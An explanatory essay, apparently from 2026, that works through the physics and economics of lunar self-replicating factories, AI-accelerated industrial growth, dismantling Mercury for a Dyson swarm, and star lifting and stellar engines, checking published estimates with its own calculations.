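Elon Musk took up the idea in February 2026, when SpaceX bought his AI company xAI. He wrote that lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space every year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". Each year's satellites would add 25 to 50 times the world's energy supply. The first year's would raise humanity's rating on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale from 0.73 to about 0.9. But even at 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take nearly four billion years. To harness a noticeable share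 of the Sun's power, the factories would have to keep multiplying until they could launch satellites far faster than Musk described.

With satellites like those planned for Starmind, that rate would mean launching two to four billion a year, with a total mass of 8 to 16 billion tonnes. The 1980 study put civilisation's annual industrial output at roughly four billion tons. The Moon would need at least 13,000 mass drivers, each launching 600,000 tons a year, and NASA's seed factory would have to double its output 26 or 27 times. Lighter satellites would reduce these figures, though probably not by enough to make the plan look achievable soon.

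Musk repeated the plan on SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, reports that he spoke of making solar panels and radiators there, which suggests that the chips would still come from Earth. Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reports that he also told investors Starship might eventually launch ten million tons a year. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires putting four into low Earth orbit. On that basis, Starship could deliver 2.5 million tons of parts to the Moon, or 1.25 kilograms for each of two billion satellites. That would cover at most the bare silicon chips, so lunar factories would have to make every circuit board, battery and cable.

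Thubron objects in *Elon Musk wants to launch AI satellites from the Moon* that a mass driver would subject satellites to 10,000 g or more, but the acceleration depends on the length of the track. Steady acceleration to a speed v over a length L is a = v²/2L, so 10,000 g corresponds to a track only about 30 metres long. A 160-metre track would reduce the acceleration to 1,800 g, which ore would survive but folded solar panels probably would not. A ten-kilometre track would reduce it to 29 g, and a hundred-kilometre track to 3 g. A longer track would require much more construction, but the objection does not rule out the launcher. Thubron also complains that Musk gave no engineering plan, cost or timetable when he described the scheme to staff, which is harder to answer.

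Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Kovac that lunar manufacturing "isn't ludicrous" and would save on fuel, which he called the most expensive part of a launch. But today's rocket hardware costs far more than the fuel, so the saving would come mainly from not needing the rocket. Kovac adds that the infrastructure would be extremely expensive and that SpaceX's space business lost $542 million in the quarter.

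### How much AI would speed this up

Computer hardware is no longer an obstacle to the 1980 design. The team estimated that the factory would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. The missing part is the ability to run a mine and a machine shop without people, which AI might provide.

Metzger and colleagues tested how much the robots' speed mattered. If robots assembled equipment three times as fast as expected, the mass launched from Earth fell to about 12 tonnes. If they were three times slower, it rose to about 83 tonnes, unless the builders took another six to eight years to keep it down. Better robots would save years but still need power, and reducing the share of each month with usable sunlight from 70% to 40% cut the industry's growth more than tenfold.

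Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of Forethought, estimate how fast industry on Earth could double if AI could do all the thinking. They call their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, perhaps through phone cameras and microphones, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves even faster.

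Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of robot industry in two ways. The first compares the output of factories with their value. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce its own worth. They think better management by AI would reduce this to a year or less. The second calculates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost about $100,000 and worked day and night at the pace of a very productive person would do $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories raises this to one or two years, and removing the cost of human thinking lowers it to about one year. The main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

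They then assume that robots get cheaper as more are built, as solar cells and many other products have. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. Thirty doublings would take about six years, compared with 30 years at a constant rate. The first few doublings take most of that time, so the forecast depends heavily on how long the first one takes and on costs continuing to fall.

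Costs cannot fall like this forever. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is absurd for a factory. They settle on days or weeks as the limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world*. Animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but a factory that starts from rock has more to do than an animal, which eats food that other organisms have already made.

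One economic objection is that factories buy metal, electricity and transport from other industries, which would also have to expand. Damon Binder, a physicist interviewed in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, tries to account for this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He still finds that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year. But a user who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. People might not want that much industry, or might not allow it. The 1980 team also warned that self-replicating factories could flood their markets and drive down prices, which would reduce the incentive to build more.

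Amdahl's law applies here too. Davidson and Hadshar accept that some machines or infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots and limit the whole expansion. They also report that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, while in-demand products such as solar panels and electric cars have doubled in about two years.

A year is therefore a reasonable guess for a highly automated economy on Earth, but an optimistic one for the Moon. The estimates rely on an economy that already has suppliers, roads and power stations, and the first lunar factory would have none of them.

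### Who would control a lunar industry

If a lunar factory cannot make its own chips, whoever supplies them can stop it from expanding, even if the factory makes the other 96% of each copy itself. Machines already on the Moon would keep working until their imported parts wore out, so an embargo would stop growth quickly and then shrink the industry over several years. The launch company would have similar power, as would the operators on Earth while the robots still needed them. The supplier, launch company and operators could all be separate parties, in different countries from the factory's owner.

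The NASA team considered deliberately keeping factories dependent. A manufacturer could sell a "mule" factory that produced goods but lacked some software or process it needed to copy itself. The team expected a black market in kits that would let mules copy themselves, and doubted that anyone could contain the technology for long. Containment might be easier on the Moon, because smugglers would need a rocket to get there. The team also asked who would own the copies if one country leased a factory from another, and suggested that the lessee might keep them and pay royalties.

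A fully closed factory would make everything it needs, so suppliers would lose their leverage. Its owner could expand it without anyone's consent, and outsiders could stop it only by taking over its communications or attacking it. The 1980 design includes an external override, but it helps only the party that controls it, and only if the machines still respond to it.

Early on, the owner has little reason to make everything on the Moon, because importing the last few per cent is cheaper. That stops being true once imports reach millions of tonnes a year. Earth would then tend to lose the leverage it had from supplying those imports, as the industry became large enough for other countries to fear. Governments that wanted to keep this leverage would have to restrict chipmaking on the Moon in advance, when the restriction would seem least necessary.

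Starting early could also bring a lasting advantage. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead". If two industries both double every year and one starts five years earlier, it stays 32 times as large until it runs short of room or materials. A latecomer that doubled faster could catch up, but it might have a worse site. The model assumes that factories work 70% of the time, which requires a high site near a pole, where the Sun seldom sets. Sites nearer the equator get about 40%. An owner who occupied the best polar sites could grow faster than its rivals and keep them out without claiming the rest of the Moon. The 1980 team expected other nations to see an American lunar factory as a "predatory attempt" to take what belongs to everyone. Even if the law supported those nations, they would need a way to enforce it against a factory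 that no longer needed anything from Earth.

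## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

The best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm would take Mercury apart for material. The Moon is too small, with less than half the mass of the collectors the plan calls for. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) presents the plan as one step in an argument about sending probes to other galaxies, which would require a very large source of energy. According to a reader who compared two versions of the paper, the journal article cuts the eight-page section on launching to one paragraph, so the details have to come from the March 2013 preprint.

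Mercury has no air to slow a launch, and its surface gravity is a little over a third of Earth's. Sunlight there is between six and seven times as strong as at Earth. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in 79 minutes. Pulling Jupiter apart would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.

### The construction model

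Robots first build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining machines and a mass driver that launches the mined material into space. Factories turn half of this material into mirrors. The other half becomes heat engines and solar cells, or goes to waste. Each collector moves into orbit around the Sun at about Mercury's distance, where its mirrors concentrate sunlight on an engine. The collector beams power back to Mercury to run more mines and mass drivers, which supply material for more collectors.

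| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| First power source | 1 km² of solar panels on Mercury |
| Sunlight caught that reaches Mercury as useful power | one third |
| Share of that power spent on lifting material | one tenth |
| Energy to lift one kilogram to escape speed | about 9 megajoules |
| Time to make material into collectors and place them in orbit | 5 years |
| Share of Mercury's mass suitable for collectors | half |
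| Area of the complete swarm | 4.21 × 10²² m² |
| Mass of the mirrors | 3.92 kg per m² |

The remaining nine-tenths of the power goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost. Armstrong and Sandberg got the mirror mass by dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, not by estimating what a mirror needs. The result is equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which they call ample. They expect the actual mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts.

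With these figures, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

Mercury's composition complicates the start of construction. The planet is about 70% metal, but most of its iron is in the core. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* puts iron at only 1% of the crust, against 29% silicon, 10% magnesium and 7% aluminium, so the first collectors would have to use those lighter elements. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the builders would eventually have to cool a hot core, but suggest that its heat could help power the work.

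### What the five years mean

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a construction time of about 36 years instead of 31, which is defensible. It also mistakenly describes the five years as "essentially the doubling time".

The 31 years cover only taking Mercury apart. The last load of material needs another five years of processing and transport before it becomes working collectors, which brings the total to about 36 years. That is probably where the post's number comes from.

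The five years are a delay between mining material and using it. If the swarm doubled only once every five years, growing from one square kilometre to full size would take about 55 doublings, or 276 years. Growth is faster because each collector powers the launch of material for many more collectors before the first of them is ready. On the preprint's figures, a square metre of collector supplies enough power to launch the material for another square metre in less than three days. In five years, the first square kilometre can therefore launch the material for more than 600 square kilometres.

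The effect of the delay is easier to see in a simplified version of the model, dA/dt = r·A(t − τ), where A is the working area, r is the new area that each unit of working area can launch in a year, and τ is the delay. The swarm settles into exponential growth at a rate λ that satisfies λ = r·e^(−λτ), and it doubles every 0.69/λ years. With the preprint's efficiencies, r is about 220, assuming that lifting a kilogram takes 5.5 megajoules, the average for the whole planet, rather than the 9 needed at the start.

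| Case | Doubling time | Time to a full swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay, as in the preprint | 8 months | 36 years |
| Five-year delay, a tenth of the lifting power | 12 months | 55 years |
| One-year delay | 2 months | 10 years |
| One-month delay | 10 days | 18 months |

Cutting the lifting power by nine-tenths adds only 19 years, which supports Armstrong and Sandberg's remark that the details matter little once the feedback loop is running. The length of the delay matters much more, but it is also the least supported number, since they chose five years mainly because it was much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit.

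Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures group, replied to *3 stages of competition for the long term future* with a simpler calculation. If a colony of machines on Mercury starts at 10⁹ kilograms, or a million tonnes, and doubles in mass every month, it reaches 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms after 48 doublings. That is close to Mercury's 3.3 × 10²³, so dismantling the planet would take about four years. The colony's starting size makes little difference. Starting with NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed would add only 13 doublings, or about a year.

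The forecast depends almost entirely on the colony doubling every month, and no one has shown that a factory can do that. At one doubling a year, Davidson and Hadshar's rough figure for automized industry on Earth, the same growth would take 48 years. Kokotajlo also said he was ignoring heat, which matters a great deal.

### The machines the model takes for granted

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They admit that the first is much easier. Their model shows that no known physical law forbids building a Dyson swarm from Mercury and that the Sun supplies far more energy than the work requires, but it does not show that anyone could build the machines.

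To fill that gap, "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, such as making things that copy themselves, and that machines can perform any task a person can. On this basis, it treats self-replicating machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia", a much weaker claim than later writers make when they discuss decades. But it also says that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury that launched material to a factory in orbit. That seems optimistic, since no spacecraft has made a controlled landing there.

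Even reaching Mercury is hard. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* estimates that entering orbit around it requires a change of speed of 12.58 kilometres a second, compared with 2.83 for Mars. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe launched in 2018, needed nine planetary flybys to get there. Mercury's surface temperature ranges from −170°C to 449°C. The paper therefore favours building on Mars, but its goal is far smaller. It proposes 5.5 billion satellites to match the world's energy use in 2019.

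The post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticises the Mercury model for leaving out what refining and infrastructure would require. The criticism about refining is only partly right, because the model uses a tenth of its power to lift material and leaves the rest for other work, including refining. The criticism about infrastructure is right. The model counts the mass of the collectors but not of the excavators, power receivers and launchers, and it sets no limit on how much the launchers can handle.

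Such a limit could be severe. Launching all of Mercury in four years would take about 140 trillion mass drivers of the kind O'Neill's group proposed for the Moon, or nearly two for every square metre of the planet's surface. The ground under them would sink by an average of 1.7 kilometres a day. Better launchers would reduce the number needed, but every machine on the surface would still have to keep moving down with the ground as it worked.

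Another reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought today's research on space mining and power beaming was as far from the machines needed as a medieval blacksmith was from a gigafactory, but that an effort larger than the Apollo programme might close the gap faster. Besides designing and running the machines, AI could plan the work, which one of the paper's authors has since described as his main difficulty. Planning means deciding how many of each machine to build at each moment, and an early mistake would slow every later doubling.

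### Waste heat

The most serious physical objection is that the machines would melt. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay published on Substack, points out that in the model, an enormous amount of power eventually goes to one small planet, which can shed heat only by radiating it. If the Sun's entire output went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away.

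The plan does not need the Sun's entire output, so the realistic figure is lower. Let E be the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules of lifting energy, f the fraction of E left at the surface as heat, t the time taken and S the planet's surface area, 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres. With an emissivity of 1, the formula for Starmind's radiators then gives a surface temperature T = (fE / σSt)^¼. If the builders take four years and leave only 1% as heat, the ground radiates at about 2,400 kelvin. Iron and most of Mercury's rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin or below.

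The same formula gives the shortest time in which builders could remove the planet without exceeding a given temperature.

| Maximum surface temperature | Heat is 1% of lifting energy | Heat equals lifting energy | Heat is nine times lifting energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 130 years | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 8 years | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 20 months | 170 years | 1,500 years |
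| 4,000 K (the most heat-resistant solids melt) | 6 months | 53 years | 470 years |

The essay uses the middle assumption. The last column shows what the preprint's energy budget implies if all of the nine-tenths of the power not used for lifting ends up as heat on the ground. Each of these times should also be two-thirds longer, because Mercury loses radiating surface as it shrinks.

Exponential growth makes the problem worse because it concentrates the work at the end. Under Kokotajlo's monthly doubling, half of Mercury's mass would leave in the final month. Even if only 1% of the energy were lost as heat, Mercury's surface would have to reach more than 5,000 kelvin to radiate it away, nearly as hot as the surface of the Sun.

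The simplest solution is to keep the heat off the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg already imagine factories in orbit, where large radiators could cool them, so much of the processing would not warm the ground. The mines, launchers and power receivers would still have to be on Mercury, but the cargo could carry away some of their heat. At a 1% loss, each kilogram would have to leave about 110 degrees hotter than it was in the ground, which seems manageable if the builders can get the heat into it. At the essay's higher loss, the heat would vaporise the cargo.

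*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers several other ways to deal with the heat. Storing it in the planet's interior would fail because rock conducts so slowly that heat would soak in only about 25 metres in a decade. Tungsten barges could float on molten ground, but every refrigerator on board would also have a hot side that might melt. Launchers could throw rock a few hundred metres up to passing "scoops", which would absorb the shock of the catch and radiate its heat in space. Heat exchangers on rings around the planet would add radiating surface. The last three ideas are not obviously impossible, but each would require more machinery to design and power.

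Heat would therefore probably rule out the 31-year schedule for a swarm as heavy as the preprint's, but the builders could still become very powerful before it slowed them. If the ground could reach 2,000 kelvin and the waste heat equaled the energy used for lifting, the launchers could still use 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than three million times the world's present energy supply. By the essay's estimate, heat would start to limit growth about two decades into the project. The swarm would then grow at a steady rate instead of repeatedly doubling.

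### Thinner collectors and asteroids

A better solution is to use less of Mercury. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs about eight grams per square metre, so a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take 0.1% of the planet. Lifting the outermost 0.1% takes about 0.17% of the energy needed to lift the whole planet. If the work were spread over four years and 1% of the energy were lost as heat, that heat would average about a third of the midday sunlight on Mercury.

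Film alone does not produce power, so the collectors also need engines or solar cells, as well as radiators and transmitters. If the unused half of Mercury went into these parts, the preprint's figures would leave about 1.3 kilograms of them for each kilowatt the swarm delivers. Starmind's satellites, which also carry computers, weigh up to 16 kilograms per kilowatt. A full swarm at that weight per kilowatt would need about six Mercuries, although equipment closer to the Sun could use smaller solar panels. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also asks whether a sheet of iron only micrometres thick could hold its shape, which may determine whether building a swarm requires dismantling a planet.

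A researcher who helped develop the Mercury model now prefers very light foil collectors. He has written that with these, Mercury would not have to be taken apart and the largest asteroids would supply enough material. Asteroids have little gravity, so launching from them takes far less energy. They are also cold and far apart, so miners could radiate heat from thousands of places at once. Kokotajlo also suggested using asteroids when he set aside the problem of heat.

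The whole asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, only 0.7% of Mercury's. With collectors as heavy as the preprint's, it would supply about 0.7% of a full swarm at Mercury's distance, which would still deliver more than 40 billion times the world's energy supply. If the collectors were made of bare film, about a seventh of the belt could be enough to surround the Sun. Sunlight in the belt is also some fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so the first doublings would be slower unless the miners brought power from elsewhere.

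*3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that metallic or stony asteroids hold more than enough material for a full swarm, which could take 20 to 60 years to build. The asteroids hold enough only if the collectors are thin. The time estimate comes from an unpublished model, and the author calls it a subjective opinion.

### Focusing sunlight on Mercury

Some critics have argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics by making sunlight more intense at Mercury than at the Sun's surface. Mirrors and lenses can't do that, because light leaving a passive optical system can have at most the surface brightness of its source (Lacki 2026, *Dust to Dust*). However many mirrors the builders used, they could at most fill Mercury's sky with images of the Sun's surface, which would heat the planet to the Sun's temperature of about 5,800 kelvin.

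That limit is about 5 × 10²¹ watts for the whole planet. The critic who raised the point in an online discussion estimated it at about 10¹⁵ watts, but used the wrong ratio between the sizes of the Sun and Mercury. Even the corrected limit is too low for the plan, because lifting Mercury in four years takes an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts, and the preprint's total budget is ten times that.

One of the paper's authors replied that collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and send it to Mercury, for example as microwaves, rather than using mirrors to deliver the power. He said the losses would not amount to orders of magnitude. This matches the preprint, in which mirrors focus light on engines within the swarm and any beaming comes afterwards. A microwave or laser beam is powered by useful work, so it can deliver more power per square metre than the Sun's surface emits. The second law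 of thermodynamics requires the swarm to radiate waste heat over a far larger area in the process. The objection therefore does not apply to the plan as written, but the receivers would still have to survive on Mercury's surface.

### Keeping the collectors apart

The collectors have to avoid hitting each other. To catch light going in every direction, their orbits must tilt at many different angles, so they cross paths at tens of kilometres a second. Lacki (2025) calculates in *Ground to Dust* that if nobody steers the collectors, the average time before a given one is hit is roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers, with further factors for the swarm's thickness and the speed of the collisions.

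For a full swarm on completely random orbits, the formula gives a collision time of about two months at Earth's distance from the Sun and two weeks at Mercury's. The swarm would break up even sooner, because each collision throws out fragments that can destroy other collectors. Lacki estimates that this cascade could grind down the swarm at Earth's distance in little more than two days.

Instead of using random orbits, builders could arrange the collectors in belts that never cross, but only a limited number of belts fit around a star. Jupiter's gravity would also disturb the belts. A steeply tilted orbit at Earth's distance from the Sun would go through a full cycle of stretching and tilting in about 150,000 years. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) discusses active steering, robots that recycle wreckage, and even removing disruptive planets as remedies.

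Collisions are a maintenance problem for an owner with working machines. Armstrong and Sandberg expect collectors to have ample energy for small corrections, and orbit designs have been published. But a dense swarm would need a guidance system that never fails for long. Anyone who could disable that system might destroy the swarm without being able to take it over, so physical control would be of little use unless it was continuous.

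*Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) considers reflectors that hover without orbiting because the push of sunlight equals the pull of gravity. In the simplest case, both forces weaken with distance at the same rate, so nothing returns a drifting reflector to its place. The paper finds simple bubbles of these reflectors unstable but concludes that others can be stable. Lacki warns that damage to a reflector's surface or steering might upset the balance.

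Shading is a smaller problem. If collectors avoid collisions but block each other's light at random, they catch a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the Sun's light, where τ is now their total area divided by the area of the sphere, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. The preprint's collectors have the same total area as the sphere, so they would catch 63%. Catching 95% would take three times the area and material.

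### Effects on Earth

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block Earth's sunlight. Earth would still receive some heat, because the collectors would give off their waste heat as infrared radiation. If they sent a third of the Sun's energy out of the solar system and radiated the rest, Earth's average temperature would fall by nearly 30 degrees, not counting the effects of spreading ice or the atmosphere's response to infrared. If they used all the energy where they collected it, Earth would receive about as much heat as before, but plants could not grow without visible light.

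A closed swarm can shed heat only outwards, so at Mercury's distance from the Sun its collectors would reach about 300°C, even after exporting a third of the energy. Heat engines suit such temperatures better than ordinary solar cells, which lose efficiency as they warm.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, looked for a place where solar cells would stay cool and life on Earth could continue. The only suitable swarms lie beyond Earth's orbit, so that sunlight reaches Earth first. But their inner faces would radiate heat back towards the planet. A complete sphere beyond Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

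Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond Mars. It would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine, and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. Earth would warm by less than 3 degrees, which is comparable to the climate change governments are trying to prevent. The swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. If Mercury's rock has the same composition throughout as its crust, that is more than four times all the silicon in the planet, so Mercury alone could not supply enough.

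A small inner swarm would do much less harm. One that covered 1% of the sky around the Sun would dim Earth's sunlight by about 1% and return some of the lost energy as infrared. It would still give its owner roughly 60 billion times the world's energy supply. But going from 1% to full coverage, which would end daylight on Earth, would require fewer than seven doublings. That would take a little over four years at the Mercury model's pace, or less than seven months if the swarm doubled every month.

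## Removing matter from the Sun and moving stars

The Sun holds about 99.9% of the solar system's mass, so builders who had used up Mercury and the asteroids would still have nearly all of the system's matter left. Star lifting means removing some of that matter from the Sun. A stellar engine, as most writers use the term, would push the Sun and its planets through the Galaxy. Both take so much energy that they make sense only after somebody has built at least a good part of a Dyson swarm.

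### Taking matter off a star

The physicist David Criswell proposed star lifting at a 1983 conference on interstellar migration and published the idea in 1985. According to *Stellar Engines and the Controlled Movement of the Sun* (Badescu and Cathcart, 2006), he wanted to remove 6.5 × 10¹⁸ tons of gas from the Sun every year for about 300 million years and store it near the Sun's poles. That adds up to nearly all of the Sun's mass. He expected the work to start between 2170 and 5650.

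The Sun already sheds more than a million tonnes a second as solar wind. The simplest way to remove more is to heat small patches of its atmosphere with lasers, microwaves or focused sunlight until gas streams away faster. Because the gas is electrically charged, magnetic fields can steer it. In one design, stations orbiting in a ring above the Sun's equator fire beams of charged particles at each other. The beams act as a huge loop of electric current, whose magnetic field bends the escaping gas into two jets, one over each pole.

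Criswell also suggested a version called "Huff-n-Puff" that needs no heating. The stations switch off the current and fall towards the Sun. When they switch it on again, the magnetic field stops their fall and squeezes the Sun's outer layers, which forces gas out at the poles. Nobody has tested any of these methods.

### The energy limit

Whatever the method, lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes at least GM/R joules, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. That is about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, some 21,000 times as much as for Mercury. The Sun radiates 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. If a swarm caught all of that and used it perfectly, it could lift about 6 × 10²² kilograms a year, a little less than the mass of the Moon. Lifting Mercury's mass in solar matter would take about five years, and lifting the whole Sun some 30 million years. The real time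 would be longer, because a star grows dimmer as it loses mass.

The Sun is therefore a poor source of heavy elements. Only about 1.5% of its gas by mass is heavier than helium, so builders would have to lift nearly 70 kilograms to get one kilogram of carbon, oxygen, iron and other heavy elements. Obtaining that kilogram would take over a million times as much energy as lifting a kilogram off Mercury. The Sun is still attractive because it contains several thousand Earth masses of these elements.

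The limit applies only to builders who get their energy from sunlight. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium turns 0.7% of its mass into energy, enough to lift more than 3,000 kilograms off the Sun. Reactors that burned the lifted gas could in principle produce more power than the Sun. But nobody knows how to build a reactor that burns ordinary hydrogen. It fuses so slowly in the Sun that the Sun lasts for billions of years, and experimental reactors on Earth use rarer forms of hydrogen that react much faster. The builders would also have to get rid of the reactors' heat.

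### A longer life for the Sun

The other reason to lift matter is to make the Sun last longer, since heavy stars burn their fuel much faster than light ones. The Sun is also slowly brightening, which will threaten life on Earth within a few billion years. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, used standard models of stellar ageing to calculate how much mass builders would have to remove to keep the sunlight on Earth constant.

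To protect Earth from the brightening Sun, builders would have to remove about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of gas from the Sun each year, or 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. If the gas stayed inside Earth's orbit, the Sun's main-sequence life, the period in which it steadily burns hydrogen, would increase from 10 to 20 billion years. If the gas left the solar system, the Sun's weaker pull would let Earth drift outwards. Earth would then need less protection, so builders would remove less mass, and the Sun's main-sequence life would be 16 billion years.

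Raising that much gas takes only about 0.03% of the Sun's output. For gas that leaves the solar system, Scoggins and Kipping get 3% because they use an earlier estimate of the energy per kilogram. That estimate has the same leading digits as the gravitational minimum, GM/R, but is a hundred times larger, which looks more like a unit error than an allowance for waste. They use the same estimate when they say that lifting gas ten times as fast could take a third of the Sun's output. The gravitational minimum at that rate is 0.3%.

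| Purpose | Matter lifted per year (kg) | Minimum share of the Sun's output | Time to lift one Mercury mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Earth's sunlight steady | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 16,500 years |
| Ten times that rate | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.3% | 1,650 years |
| Criswell's proposal | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 10% | 50 years |
| Energy limit | 6 × 10²² | 100% | 5 years |

At the second of these rates, builders could turn the Sun into a red dwarf with a tenth of its present mass in about nine billion years. Such a star lasts for trillions of years, partly because its gas mixes thoroughly, which lets it burn nearly all its hydrogen. Scoggins and Kipping suggest that its owners might keep it going for about 50 trillion years by feeding it the stored gas and removing the helium it makes. But it would give off roughly a thousandth of the Sun's present light, and Earth would freeze in its present orbit, so people who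 wanted the longest-lasting star would disagree with people who wanted to keep living on Earth.

These lifetimes are approximate. The calculation treats a star that has lost mass as if it had always had its lower mass, although its core would contain more helium than such a star's. It also leaves out the engineering.

Anyone who only wants to save life on Earth has options that take less energy than star lifting. Moving Earth outwards with repeated asteroid flybys would take about as much energy as the Sun radiates in a month, while Scoggins and Kipping estimate that star lifting would take a million times as much. They also estimate that a ship carrying ten billion people at a tenth of the speed of light would need about as much energy as the Sun radiates in 20 minutes, though they consider the estimate very conservative and doubt that a journey on that scale is practical. Star lifting makes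 more sense for owners who plan to use the Sun for longer than it would naturally last.

### Moving the Sun with a mirror

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky suggested in a 1948 lecture that people might accelerate the Sun to 1,000 kilometres a second and reach Alpha Centauri in about a thousand years. He proposed using fusion jets fed by matter from the Sun and planets. At that speed, the Sun's kinetic energy would equal the energy it radiates in about 80 million years. An engine that supplied this energy within a thousand years would need about 80,000 times the Sun's power output.

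In 1987, Leonid Shkadov published the first detailed design for moving the Sun. A huge curved mirror hovers on one side of the Sun, where the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. The mirror reflects light that would have escaped on that side, so more light leaves on the other side. Because light carries momentum, the Sun and mirror recoil in the mirror's direction, and gravity keeps them together.

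Sunlight carries away momentum at a total rate of L/c, about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ newtons, where L is the Sun's luminosity and c is the speed of light. This is the maximum thrust for any engine driven by sunlight alone. A mirror that covers a fraction f of the sky around the Sun gives a thrust of fL/c, so one that covers half the sky reaches half the limit. *Constraints on the abundance of 0.01c stellar engines in the Milky Way* (Lingam and Loeb, 2020) has a matching speed formula, which gives about 10 metres a second after a million years.

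The mirror needs little material. Badescu and Cathcart give a density of 1.55 grams per square metre, about twice that of Wright's lightest film, because reflected light pushes twice as hard as absorbed light. At Earth's orbital distance, a mirror covering half the sky as seen from the Sun would therefore have about the same mass as a complete sphere of that film.

A stellar engine, which would move a star using a giant reflector, is hard to keep in place. In *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, Colin McInnes finds that a uniform flat reflector above a star is always unstable, but one supported by a heavy ring can be stable. Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) points out that a stable structure could outlast its builders. It would then keep pushing the star with nobody controlling it.

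The mirror would also heat Earth. The Sun would have to release all its energy through the uncovered side, so its surface would get hotter. Shkadov's mirror covers only about 7% of the sky, and Badescu and Cathcart say the Sun's temperature would stay close to today's. The change would be small for a star, but by their formula the uncovered side would shine about 7% brighter, enough to warm Earth by four or five degrees before any climate feedback. With a mirror around half the Sun, the uncovered side would shine twice as brightly, and the builders would have to shade Earth.

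### Moving it with a jet

In 2019 the astrophysicist Matthew Caplan published a much faster design, developed with the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt, according to Vice's *Physicist Proposes Turning the Sun Into a Gigantic Engine*. It combines a stellar engine with star lifting. Centauri Dreams' *Moving a Civilization* (2026) describes how it works. Mirrors in a Dyson swarm focus sunlight on part of the Sun's surface and drive gas off it. Electric or magnetic fields funnel the gas into an engine, which separates the hydrogen from the helium. Fusion reactors burn the helium and shoot a jet out of the solar system. On its own, the jet would drive the engine into the Sun, so accelerators fire the hydrogen back at it. This keeps the two apart and pushes the Sun ahead of the engine.

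A jet can produce more thrust than L/c, the limit for light, because slow, heavy exhaust carries more momentum than light for the same energy. Caplan's best case is an acceleration of about 10⁻⁹ metres per second squared, some 1,600 times what light could produce.

| Engine | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after a million years | Distance after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shkadov's mirror, 7% of the sky | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 m/s | 0.002 light-years |
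| Mirror covering half the sky | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 10 m/s | 0.017 light-years |
| Limit for light, L/c | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 20 m/s | 0.03 light-years |
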